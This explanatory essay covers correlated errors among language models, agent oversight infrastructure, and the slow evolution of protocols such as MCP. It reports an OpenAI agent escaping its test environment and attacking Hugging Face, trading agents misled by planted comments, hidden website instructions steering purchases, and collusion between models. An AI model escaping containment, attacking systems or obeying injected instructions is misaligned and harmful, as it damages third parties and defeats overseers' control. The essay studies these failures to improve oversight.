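Two accurate models often agree because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. When 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On another test, with 349 models and mostly ten choices per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random guessing.

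Random guessing is a weak baseline for how often models agree on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People would probably also agree on them more often than chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it looked attractive.

Kim and colleagues also looked at what predicts whether two models agree on wrong answers. On the 71-model test, agreement rose by only 2 percentage points when the models had the same developer, but by more than 13 points when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger test, sharing a developer added 7 points, sharing an architecture added 8, and greater accuracy added 5. Choosing models from different companies therefore helps, but the best models may still make the same mistakes.

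Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since a faulty key marks two good models wrong for giving the same correct answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for such mistakes on a different task, roughly estimating unknown quantities. About 5.5% of the answers in the key looked suspect, and removing them changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

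In the same tests, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. If *n* estimates are equally noisy and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the noise as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With 30 estimates and a correlation of 0.591, the result is 1.65, so asking 30 times is worth less than asking two independent sources.

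Forecasts from different models look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but the comparison is loose because that range comes from earlier research. Also, when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction, so their errors correlate even if they have nothing else in common.

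### Does it help to ask several models?

A vote among 15 models on the Colombian law questions was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick it. Correlated errors are one reason, and weaker models outvoting better ones is probably another.

Choosing carefully which models to combine can reduce correlated failure. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that the most accurate models would form the best team if their errors were independent. Because their errors are correlated, a mixed team with lower average accuracy can beat a team of top models that make the same mistakes.

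But knowing who developed two models is a poor guide to whether their errors will differ. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model, from different developers, had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The study covered only six setups, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it fits Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy.

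Shared errors also make it harder to use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given too. Letting agents discuss their answers may not fix this. Reid and colleagues warn of *conformity bias*, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating them independently.

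### How much of the similarity is just difficulty?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) found that estimates of monoculture can virtually disappear depending on the analyst's choice of baseline, models and questions. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and all questions are equally hard, both will be right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. But if both models always get the easy half of the questions right and each gets 60% of the hard half right, they will match on 76% of questions, even if their errors on the hard half are independent. An analyst who ignores difficulty would attribute the extra 8 percentage points to monoculture.

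Eckhardt and Lee made the same point about separately written programs, which tend to fail together on difficult inputs. If the agents at a town's bakeries all fail at once, the town has no bread, whether they failed because their models were alike or because the task was hard. But the cause matters when choosing a remedy, since using different models helps much less if the task is hard for all of them.

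### Similar by default or similar on purpose?

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) distinguished two kinds of similarity. *Primary monoculture* is how alike agents are by default, and *strategic monoculture* is how they adjust that similarity when rewarded for matching or differing. The researchers asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a color or a flower, across 12 topics. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match an unseen partner's answer, or differ from it, to earn a reward.

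| Chance that partners gave the same answer | No reason to match or differ | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models responded to the incentives, but they were much better than people at matching each other and worse at differing from each other. Using different models helped a lot when the goal was to differ.

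If a mill breaks down, its 25 customers' agents each have to choose one of three other mills. They should spread out, but agents that run on the same model may mostly choose the same mill and overload it. An agent that picks at random has a two-thirds chance of choosing a different mill from any other given agent, however that agent chooses.

The models matched less often when Ballestero and colleagues told them to list up to 100 answers and choose one at random. With that instruction, copies of the same model matched 12% of the time, and different models matched 4% of the time. Models that reason at length before answering also matched less often. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched copies of themselves 11% and 12% of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well match less often.

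### Errors that do not average out

When many traders make independent mistakes, the mistakes mostly cancel. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why this doesn't work for common mistakes. They split each trader's action into a response to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a residual that covers everything else. If the residuals have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average across *N* traders is

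ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / *N*.

The second term shrinks as the number of traders grows, but the first does not. If σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.5, the variance is 0.55 with ten traders and still 0.5005 with a thousand.

Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. A single model's residuals had a variance of 0.021, and averaging across more traders could not reduce the variance below about 0.010. Pairs of more capable models had more correlated residuals, but sharing a developer made no significant difference.

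That evidence is weaker than it looks. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs aren't independent observations. Ross and colleagues also derived the limit from their formula and checked it by resampling up to eight models at a time, rather than by adding more agents to a market.

In simulated markets, copies of one language model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120, then fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced more of the random traders. The agents' similar behavior was useful as long as they had good information.

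The result reversed when every agent received eight comments each round saying that the asset's estimated value was 25% to 30% too high. The average pricing error was five to seven times as large in markets with only language-model traders as in markets with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

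The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested whether they would follow bad instructions. Each market used copies of a single model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture of models would have been safer. In Ross and colleagues' theory, a mixture removes errors peculiar to one family of models but not errors caused by every model reading the same false news. The second kind of error belongs in the same category as failures of shared services, such as a corrupted directory of mills.

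### Is monoculture as bad as its critics say?

Raghavan, who proved the original result with Kleinberg, later co-wrote a partial defense of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines three objections to monoculture, mainly in hiring.

The best-known objection is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, they will all reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar situation, in which 20 firms each chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random.

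Hedden and Raghavan reply that an interview is often worth little if it doesn't lead to a job, and that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, 10 go without a job whether firms use one algorithm or many. With many algorithms, someone whom every firm ranks second can still end up unemployed. Successful applicants may prefer a single algorithm because it gets them offers from several firms to choose from. Kim and colleagues also found this effect when they matched applicants to a fixed number of jobs.

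This reply is convincing for jobs but weaker for many decisions agents will make. If every shop's agent wrongly treats a customer as a fraudster, she can't buy anything, and no other customer gains from her rejection. A shop using a different model might have served her.

The second objection is about agency. One version is that people can't improve their chances after a rejection if every firm uses the same score, and the opposite version is that a single score is too easy to game. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm would account for new qualifications, and that having many algorithms favors people with the time and money to send more applications. People can also game one firm's algorithm when there are many. Hedden and Raghavan think these effects depend too much on the setting to favor either side.

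Hedden and Raghavan find the third objection, that a single algorithm wastes information, more convincing. With several independent judgments, firms can find good candidates that they would miss with only one. But real judgments aren't fully independent, and a firm can profit by looking for information its rivals lack. A shared algorithm could also average everyone's judgments. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, the averaging algorithm did best, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They doubt whether anyone would pay to collect all the information this average needs.

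They find the lost-exploration version most compelling. Suppose the best mill in the region delivers late on its first two orders because of a flood. If all the bakeries' agents share their records and always choose the mill with the best average, they may never try that mill again. If separate groups of agents keep their own records, one group will probably try it in a better week. In simulations with two options and 1,000 choices, having more independent groups raised the chance of learning which option was better. An algorithm could explore on purpose, but few customers want it to experiment with their orders.

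Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. However, none of the three objections they discuss is about an outage or attack that hits every copy of a model at once, so a company could accept their whole argument and still have good reason to worry about that.

### Do common protocols spread model choice or concentrate it?

If a company connects its agent to 40 tools through one model supplier's private interface, it has to rebuild those connections to change suppliers. With MCP, it can keep the tool servers and replace the model. It still has to test how the new model behaves, but switching takes much less work.

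Easier switching between models could reduce monoculture. A new supplier's model can use existing tools from its first day, and a company can keep a second model ready in case the first goes down. But if companies had been using different models mainly because switching was hard, easier switching could lead them all to the same one. Ross and colleagues point out that each company has an incentive to use the most capable model available, even if everyone would be better off with more variety.

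None of the studies above tested how a protocol affects the choice of model, so the evidence is indirect. LiteLLM's tens of millions of downloads suggest that many developers want to be able to use models from different companies, but they don't show how many actually do.

Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation comes closest to testing what happens when firms seek out the best model. Firms hired the best applicants when each used a recent model from one of five companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than the errors of randomly selected models. Among the setups with language models, firms did worst when they all used the same one. But Kim and colleagues picked that model at random, so the simulation doesn't show what would happen if every firm chose the best model.

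The effect of concentration depends a lot on the type of failure. In the tests with rough estimates, errors had a correlation of 0.906 when both estimates came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different ones. If many agents are spread evenly over five such models, two random agents have a 20% chance of using the same one, and the average correlation is 0.2 × 0.906 + 0.8 × 0.591 = 0.65. If they all use one model, the average is 0.91. Most of the correlation in everyday errors would therefore remain even if companies chose very different models.

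If five models are equally popular, however, an outage of one stops only a fifth of the agents, at least until they switch, rather than all of them as it would with a single model. The same is true of an attack that works on only one model.

Easy switching may also lead companies to change models at the same time. If companies moved most agents to a new model in the week of its release, a flaw in it would reach all those agents before anyone had used the model for long, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update reached its customers in a single morning.

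The author guesses that common protocols will lead each company to use more models, but that companies will choose similar ones. Many might use the same expensive model for difficult work, the same cheap one for simple lookups and the same backup. Each company would then be better protected against an outage at its main supplier, but the backup could be overloaded if many of them switched to it at once.

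Cloud companies and other businesses that route requests to models could test this guess by publishing each model's monthly share of agents' requests. The most useful figures would cover the same companies before and after they adopted MCP, along with similar companies that hadn't. Simply comparing adopters with everyone else could mislead, because companies that adopt a protocol early may also be quicker to try the newest model. It would also help to know how many companies switch models within a month of a major release, and how many manage to move to a second supplier during an outage.

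To measure how often agents fail together, researchers would need to know what share of agents use each model. They would also have to give several current models the same real tasks, such as ordering flour from a supplier that counts in sacks, and record which models make the same mistake.

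## What do common protocols offer to oversight?

The connections that can make agents fail together can also make it easier to see what they are doing. Someone who oversees an agent, such as its owner, an auditor or a company it trades with, needs to know which agent acted, what it did, for whom and with what permission, and may need to stop it. A company can get this information about its own agents from its private records. When agents from two companies deal with each other, each company has only part of the record, and an outsider can check the record only if the parts can be matched.

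For that, the companies need common records, such as signed permissions and log entries, more than they need a single protocol.

### One purchase, checked step by step

The restaurant's owner lets her agent spend up to $50 on flour, and overnight it buys 50 kilograms for $30. A month later, an auditor wants to check the purchase.

The auditor first needs to know which agent placed the order. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency, says people often give an agent their own password. If the owner had done that, the supplier's records would suggest that she had placed the order herself. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The agent can then sign its order with a private key, and the supplier can check the signature with the matching public key. If the supplier keeps the signed order, the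 auditor can repeat the check without taking the supplier's word for it. However, the signature shows only that the signer had the key, which could have been stolen.

The auditor next checks what each agent was permitted to do. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) want agents to act under delegated authority instead of impersonating users, with a grant from the owner that names the agent and states what it may do. If the restaurant's agent passes the job to a specialist purchasing agent, it should pass on no more authority than it has. It might set a limit of $35, and the auditor can then confirm that 50 ≥ 35 ≥ 30. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification meant to carry authority along such a chain and narrow it on the way. But the OpenID Foundation (2026), which publishes identity standards, told NIST that many identity systems can't yet reliably handle permissions as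 detailed as agents need.

Checking each link in the chain separately can also miss overspending. If the restaurant's agent gives two purchasing agents a limit of $35 each, both grants are below the owner's $50 limit, but together the agents can spend $70. The auditor can catch this only with records from both branches and an identifier that ties them to the owner's original grant. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that OAuth tokens can't link an agent to the sub-agents it creates, so they don't provide such an identifier.

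The log shows what the agent did. An entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "entry": 4182,
  "time": "2026-12-04T02:14:09Z",
  "agent": "buyer-7.restaurant.example",
  "on_behalf_of": "restaurant-owner",
  "permission": "flour-max-50-usd",
  "action": "purchase",
  "quantity": { "value": 50, "unit": "kg" },
  "price_usd": 30,
  "supplier": "mill.example",
  "previous_hash": "9c41e7..."
}
```

The last field is a hash of the previous entry, so if someone changes the price in entry 4182, its hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 4183. The restaurant could still rewrite every later entry to match, so someone outside the restaurant should keep a copy of a recent hash. The auditor can also check the supplier's log, which should show the same quantity and price. Software can compare thousands of purchases this way, but only if both logs record quantities in the same unit, such as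 kilograms.

Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for a clear distinction between what a person intended and what the agent did. If a truck arrives with 1,250 kilograms of flour, the auditor can compare the owner's permission with the agent's log to see whether the owner requested too much or the agent ordered more than the owner allowed.

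The log doesn't show why the agent chose this supplier. Perhaps another mill offered the same flour for $26, and the agent paid more to get an earlier delivery or because it obeyed an instruction hidden on the chosen mill's website. A record of everything the agent read could expose that instruction, but it wouldn't prove that the instruction caused the choice. FIPA's testers had much the same problem when they needed to know what an agent believed. The auditor can enforce the $50 limit without knowing the agent's reasons, so common records work much better for rules about actions than for rules about motives.

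### Stopping an agent

If the agent starts ordering flour every hour, the owner can cancel its permission, but the suppliers need to know that the permission has been canceled. Before accepting each order, they could check with the service that issued the permission. Or the service could issue credentials that expire quickly and stop renewing them when the owner cancels. NIST favors short-lived credentials, mainly because a thief can keep using a long-lived one. In September, NIST (2026) also finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

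Faster cancellation makes the identity service a more dangerous common cause of failure. With credentials that last an hour, a canceled agent keeps its access for up to an hour, and for 30 minutes on average. With five-minute credentials, it keeps access for at most five minutes, but every agent has to renew 12 times an hour. If agents renew only when their credentials expire, and at evenly spread times, a 15-minute outage of the service cuts off a quarter of the agents with one-hour credentials by the time it ends. It cuts off all of those with five-minute credentials within the first five minutes. Renewing early helps a lot, because an agent that renews a one-hour credential every 30 minutes can get through any outage shorter than 30 minutes.

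Several services could also issue credentials in the same format, so that an outage at one would affect only its own customers. South and colleagues warn against separate proprietary identity systems, because developers would have to integrate each one and each would bring its own security weaknesses. A common format removes the repeated integration work but only some of the security risk, since a supplier that accepts credentials from ten services is exposed to a break-in at any of them. Accepting several services still seems better than relying on one, because the supplier can drop a compromised service and keep trading with customers of the others.

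The owner could also insist on approving every order. NIST warns that people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them, a habit that attackers already exploit by flooding people with login prompts. Such approvals look normal in the log, but an auditor can learn very little from them. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one remedy. The owner might approve a week's flour purchases on Monday, and the agent would check in again only if it needed to depart from the plan.

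NIST's advice grew out of its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which asked what information is essential for identifying an agent. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). *Back to the Future* announced a follow-up on principles for durable design, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on October 27.

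The project is aimed at agents a company knows about. It doesn't yet cover outside agents from untrusted sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. A mill that takes orders from strangers' agents needs help with those. Even large organizations have trouble with their own agents. US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the federal government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

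### The case for agent infrastructure

Chan and colleagues argue that training agents to behave well won't be enough, just as roads need traffic lights as well as trained drivers. They use *agent infrastructure* to mean the systems and shared protocols outside agents that are also needed. These include ways to trace actions to agents and people, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and repair harm.

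Their most interesting argument is that other parties can make agents safer by refusing to deal with unsafe ones. Web browsers warn people about sites that don't use HTTPS. Similarly, a mill could turn away agents that lack a certificate showing they have certain safeguards. Those agents could then do less damage, and developers would have a reason to add the safeguards.

This works only if the certificates are reliable. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. Sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, perhaps because dubious sites had more to gain from certification. There are also some claims no one can currently certify, such as that an agent will never break a safety rule.

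Another proposal is to give agents a separate entrance to online services. If malicious text starts copying itself from agent to agent, a site can close that entrance and keep serving people, which would limit the cascades that a shared protocol makes more likely. In January 2025, Chan and colleagues thought encouraging such entrances might be urgent, because agents could soon become good at using websites made for people. Agents have since come close to human scores on the WebArena tests, so sites will probably have to attract them to a separate entrance with faster service or higher limits.

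Chan and colleagues also want systems for undoing an agent's actions, since canceling an agent's permission to buy flour doesn't return the flour it has already bought. Sellers may resist because frequent reversals make demand hard to predict. Owners may also supervise their agents less if someone else pays for the mistakes, so Chan and colleagues suggest insurance with a premium or deductible.

These proposals differ in how much they depend on other companies. Agent identifiers are useful only if others recognize them. Reversals and *oversight layers*, which flag risky actions so that someone can step in, help even if few companies adopt them. The paper catalogs these proposals without testing them, but this distinction seems right, and it means a company can do a lot to control its own agents before anyone agrees on a standard.

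### What the protocols leave out

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examines whether a group of agents could use existing protocols to make decisions under agreed rules. It applies six criteria, drawn from organizational theory, research on multi-agent systems, and company governance standards, to the specifications of five protocols as of June 2026: MCP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

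| Criterion | What the protocol has to define | Partial support |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | How agents join a group, receive roles and leave | A2A, ACP, ERC-8004 |
| Deliberation | How agents take turns and challenge claims | ACP |
| Voting | How the group combines its members' positions | None |
| Dissent | How the final record preserves minority views | None |
| Human escalation | When and how a decision goes to a person | None |
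| Audit | A tamper-evident log for reconstructing the decision | MCP, ERC-8004 |

Kang and Diponegoro judged that none of the five protocols fully met any of the six criteria. ACP and ERC-8004 each partially met two, MCP and A2A each partially met one, and ANP did not meet any, even partially.

In their example, five agents have to decide whether a software design complies with company rules. A security agent objects that nobody has shown the design encrypts stored data. The agents vote without seeing each other's positions, and the objection stays on the record. If their average confidence is below 0.6, the decision goes to a vice president. A2A could carry all these messages, but it has no standard way to mark one as a vote or an objection, so an agent from another company might not know it had to preserve the objection.

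Kang and Diponegoro's scoring is strict in places. MCP lets a server ask a person for input, and an A2A task can pause for authorization. They count neither as human escalation, because the protocols don't define what should trigger it. But their definition of "partial" covers features that meet some of a criterion's requirements, so both could reasonably have earned a point. The study also predates MCP's July version, and one of its two top scorers, ACP, had already merged into A2A.

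It's also unclear that a protocol should include voting. The restaurant's agent doesn't need a vote to buy flour, and a company whose agents do vote can write its own rules. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that developers can build governance on top of these protocols, but they also cite an experiment in which public governance rules cut collusion between language models from 50% to 5.6%. The experiment is good evidence that such rules can matter, but it doesn't show that they belong in MCP or A2A.

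For most oversight, the gaps in audit and human escalation matter more than the lack of voting. A2A has an optional extension that adds identifiers for tracing a task across systems, but it doesn't make the log tamper-evident. Xiong and colleagues also expect companies to need better audit trails than A2A guarantees. Developers could add such trails as another extension. Kang and Diponegoro found no governance extensions in June, but thought the gap could narrow significantly within 6 to 12 months.

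### Agents that stay outside the protocol

An agent that breaks into a computer system is unlikely to identify itself. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) discusses an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own evaluation. But Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the connection emerged only when the two investigations came together.

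Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent without its cooperation. An authority acting for the victim puts a distinctive code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, in text that the agent will read. If the agent uses a hosted model, that text normally goes to the model's supplier as input. The authority then asks the supplier to search its logs from a short period for the code and identify the account the agent was using. Six random letters and digits have about 2.2 billion combinations, so an accidental match is very unlikely.

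A malicious operator could strip out such codes before the model sees them. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use features that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so that removing them makes the agent worse at its job. In their tests, the codes worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to hide, and the task features still worked when the operator tried to disguise them.

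This method doesn't work on agents that run entirely on their operator's own computers, and it requires the supplier to keep logs and cooperate. But it weakens the case for making every agent carry an identifier, because investigators can trace many unregistered agents after they cause harm. Identifiers are still better for prevention, since a mill can check one before accepting an order.

Well-behaved agents also act outside the protocol when they click through a website or use an ordinary programming interface. The author thinks it slightly more likely than not that agents will mostly use tools in these ways by 2029. If they do, a log of MCP calls would miss most of their actions. The application running the agent should therefore keep the log, and record website clicks and MCP calls in the same format.

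### Who else can follow the agent?

Records that help an auditor track an agent can also be used to track its owner. If the restaurant's agent shows the same identifier to its mills, bank and insurer, those companies could combine their records to work out how well the restaurant is doing. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could put people in danger and discourage whistleblowers. Attackers who learn which websites an agent often visits could also plant malicious instructions on those sites.

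The agent could use a different identifier with each company, while a trusted intermediary keeps the list that connects the identifiers. Chan and colleagues compare the intermediary to an internet provider, which can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. Separate identifiers would make casual tracking harder, although the mills and the bank might still match records by delivery address or payment time. The intermediary's list would also be very attractive to thieves, and one leak would expose every customer on it.

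Common credentials make exclusion easier too. If every mill relies on the same identity service and that service wrongly blocks the restaurant's agent, the owner may not be able to buy flour through an agent at all. It would help if mills accepted credentials from several services and the owner could appeal quickly. Many transactions also don't need a legal identity. A company selling price reports for a few cents mostly needs to know it will get paid.

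### One protocol or one record format?

| What the overseer wants to do | What the companies need to share |
|---|---|
| Ask the owner before an unusual purchase | Nothing |
| Identify the agent behind an order | A way to sign orders and publish keys |
| Check that the order was within its permission | A format for permissions |
| Compare the buyer's log with the seller's | A format for log entries and an identifier for each purchase |
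| Cancel a permission everywhere within minutes | A protocol for sending or checking cancellations |
| Let one company's agent pass authority to another's | A common protocol, or a converter that both companies trust |

The restaurant could order from one mill over A2A and from another through that mill's website, and an auditor could still check both purchases if the companies recorded them the same way. Cancellation and delegation need more agreement than record-keeping does, because the two companies' programs have to be able to process each other's messages before the purchase goes through.

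A common record format also carries less risk of correlated failure than live checks through a shared service. If the auditor's software breaks down, the bakeries still get their flour, and the auditor can try again the next day. But if every order needs a live check with the same identity service, a fault in that service can stop all the orders. So companies should probably agree on records first and be more careful about adding live checks, which make the most sense for large payments. A common format can still cause every auditor to miss the same problem, for example if it leaves out the unit of quantity.

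## Can an unsafe convention be changed once many depend on it?

If a common record format omits the unit of quantity, someone can add it to the specification in an afternoon. But the repair works only once thousands of companies have changed their programs to use the new field. Comparable repairs to the internet have taken one to three decades. MCP has changed much faster so far, although companies had selfish reasons to adopt its biggest change.

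### Why repairs stall

Upgrading first has immediate drawbacks, but much of the benefit arrives only when others upgrade too. Email's basic protocol, SMTP, dates from 1982 and lets a sender put any address in the "from" line. Suppose a share *s* of senders now sign their messages and a share *r* of receivers check the signatures. If signing and checking are unrelated, the checks cover *s* × *r* of all mail, or only 4% if both shares are 20%. At those shares, a bakery that starts signing protects its name only with the 20% of receivers that check. A receiver that refused unsigned mail would lose 80% of its genuine messages, so it keeps accepting unsigned mail, and forgeries still get through.

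Old versions also have to keep working during the move, which can leave the flaw in place. If a mill's server accepts both a safe version of a protocol and an unsafe one, an attacker will use the unsafe one.

Protocol designers usually leave room for later changes, such as a version number or a list of optional features. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) explains why these extension points often fail when somebody needs them. A program that has only ever received one value may crash or drop the connection when it receives another, and nobody discovers the bug until the value changes, by which time the program may be running on millions of machines.

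TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, became difficult to update. The browser was supposed to announce the highest version it supported, and the server was supposed to choose the highest version both supported. But so many servers and network devices failed when they received an unfamiliar version number that the designers of TLS 1.3 had to invent another way to announce it. Intermediaries such as firewalls caused some of these problems, but Thomson and Pauly think the programs at the two ends of a connection cause them more often.

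Even rare failures can stop a change. If a request passes through five programs and each has a 1% chance of mishandling a new field, about 5% of requests fail, and few companies would accept that for a feature their customers can't see. A change is much easier to introduce if it doesn't depend on wide support. Multipath TCP lets one connection use several network routes, and the connection continues over a single route if something on the way blocks the feature. TCP Fast Open, which starts connections faster, needed wide support. Very few network paths failed to accept it, but Thomson and Pauly report that this was enough to prevent its deployment.

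The best way to keep a protocol changeable is to use its extension points all the time. People keep inventing new header fields for email, so mail programs have had to ignore fields they don't recognize. Some browsers imitate this by occasionally offering servers meaningless options, a practice called *greasing*, to reveal early which servers can't handle unknown options. But greasing tests only a small part of the extension mechanism, and it doesn't work for every kind of version negotiation.

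An extension point that has become unusable can sometimes be restored if suppliers stop accommodating the systems that mishandle it. For years, software that looks up internet addresses worked around servers that mishandled extensions to DNS. In February 2019, the main suppliers removed the workaround together. Thomson and Pauly report that this took enormous coordination and made a small number of websites unreachable for most people.

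### Three slow repairs

| | Email | Routing | IPv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Anyone can forge a sender | Any network can claim another's addresses | Too few addresses |
| Repair available | 2006 | 2011 | 1995 |
| What moved it | Google and Yahoo set rules for bulk senders | Large carriers rejected false routes | Mobile networks ran short of addresses |
| Adoption | 47.7% of leading email domains publish a DMARC policy (2025) | Signed records cover half of IPv4 routes (May 2024) | Close to half of Google's users (2025) |

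The first widely used fix for email was the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), which lets a domain's owner list the computers allowed to send its mail. Its designers put the list in a general-purpose DNS text record because DNS was so hard to extend that a new record type would have taken years to work everywhere. A later addition, DMARC, lets the owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails the checks.

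Email authentication was voluntary until February 2024, when Google and Yahoo began to require it from companies that send mail in bulk. A shop that ignored the rule risked losing email contact with every customer who used Gmail, so it had reason to comply even if few small receivers checked. Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages that year. EasyDMARC, which sells email security tools, found that the share of 1.8 million leading domains with a DMARC policy rose from 27.2% in 2023 to 47.7% in 2025. But only 7.7% had a policy that instructed receivers to reject forgeries outright, and many of the other policies only requested reports.

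Routing had a similar weakness. In February 2008, Pakistan's main telecom company tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally told the rest of the internet to send it YouTube's traffic. Much of the world lost the site for about two hours. Since 2011, the registries that allocate internet addresses have let holders sign a record of which network may announce them. These records have no effect unless other networks reject announcements that contradict them. AT&T began rejecting them in 2019, and most of the largest carriers followed over the next few years. When a large carrier rejects a false route, it also protects the smaller networks that get their routes from it, so a few companies could make signing worthwhile for everyone else. The records still prove only where a route should begin, so an attacker can get around them by pretending to be a neighbor of the rightful network.

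IPv6 is the clearest case of an installed base holding back a replacement, although it fixed a shortage of addresses rather than a security flaw. IPv4 has about 4.3 billion addresses. A computer that uses only IPv4 can't talk directly to one that uses only IPv6, so early adopters had to run both and gained almost nothing. Address translation let a household or office share one IPv4 address. This converter reduced the pressure to move, as Farrell and Saloner's model would predict.

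The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011. Mobile companies had to connect huge numbers of phones, so they then had their own reasons to switch to IPv6, whatever anyone else did. India's Jio built its 2016 network around IPv6, and Apple began requiring iPhone apps to work on networks without IPv4. Amazon has charged its cloud customers about $44 a year for each public IPv4 address since 2024. The share of Google's users who connect over IPv6 rose from under 1% in mid-2012 to close to half in 2025, thirty years after engineers published the first specification.

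### Five versions of MCP

The dates in *Day 14 MCP 支援 X？* (mikewang, 2026), a Chinese-language developer's guide, show that MCP had no such delays in its first two years.

| Version | Months since the last | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| November 5, 2024 | – | First release, with no standard for authorization |
| March 26, 2025 | 5 | Optional authorization based on OAuth; messages in batches |
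| June 18, 2025 | 3 | Batches removed; tighter authorization |
| November 25, 2025 | 5 | Experimental support for long tasks |
| July 28, 2026 | 8 | Sessions removed; long tasks moved to an extension |
| March 30, 2027 (planned) | 8 | Not yet settled |

The maintainers added message batching in one version and removed it in the next, less than three months later. Too many systems depend on email for anyone to add and remove a feature that quickly.

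Authorization in MCP shows that changing a specification doesn't necessarily change what people run. A year after MCP added authorization rules, Bloomberry (2026) surveyed companies' MCP servers and found that 38.7% of those whose authentication method it could determine had none. Some servers, such as one that publishes the weather, don't need authentication, but the unprotected servers included some with tools named `confirm_transfer` and `create_refund`.

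### What changed in July 2026

Before July, a client first identified itself to the server, which could give it a session number to include in every later request. A busy service runs many copies of its server, and only the copy that issued the number had a record of the session, so the operator had to send each client back to the same copy or give all the copies a shared database. The new version removes that first step and the session, and each request carries what the server needs to process it. If the restaurant's agent builds up an order over several calls, the server can return an order number, which the model passes back in the next call.

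Requests over the web must also put the operation and the tool's name in HTTP headers, so a gateway can route or block a request without reading its body. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the release candidate, servers reject a request if its headers and body don't match. Otherwise, an attacker could get a call to a dangerous tool past the gateway by putting a harmless tool's name in the header.

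The maintainers deprecated several features, meaning that they still work but new programs shouldn't use them. One was protocol-level logging, which *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes as redundant because better monitoring tools exist. Another was Dynamic Client Registration, which lets an agent register itself with each login service it uses. Under the replacement, the agent's developer publishes a file describing the agent, and login services read that file.

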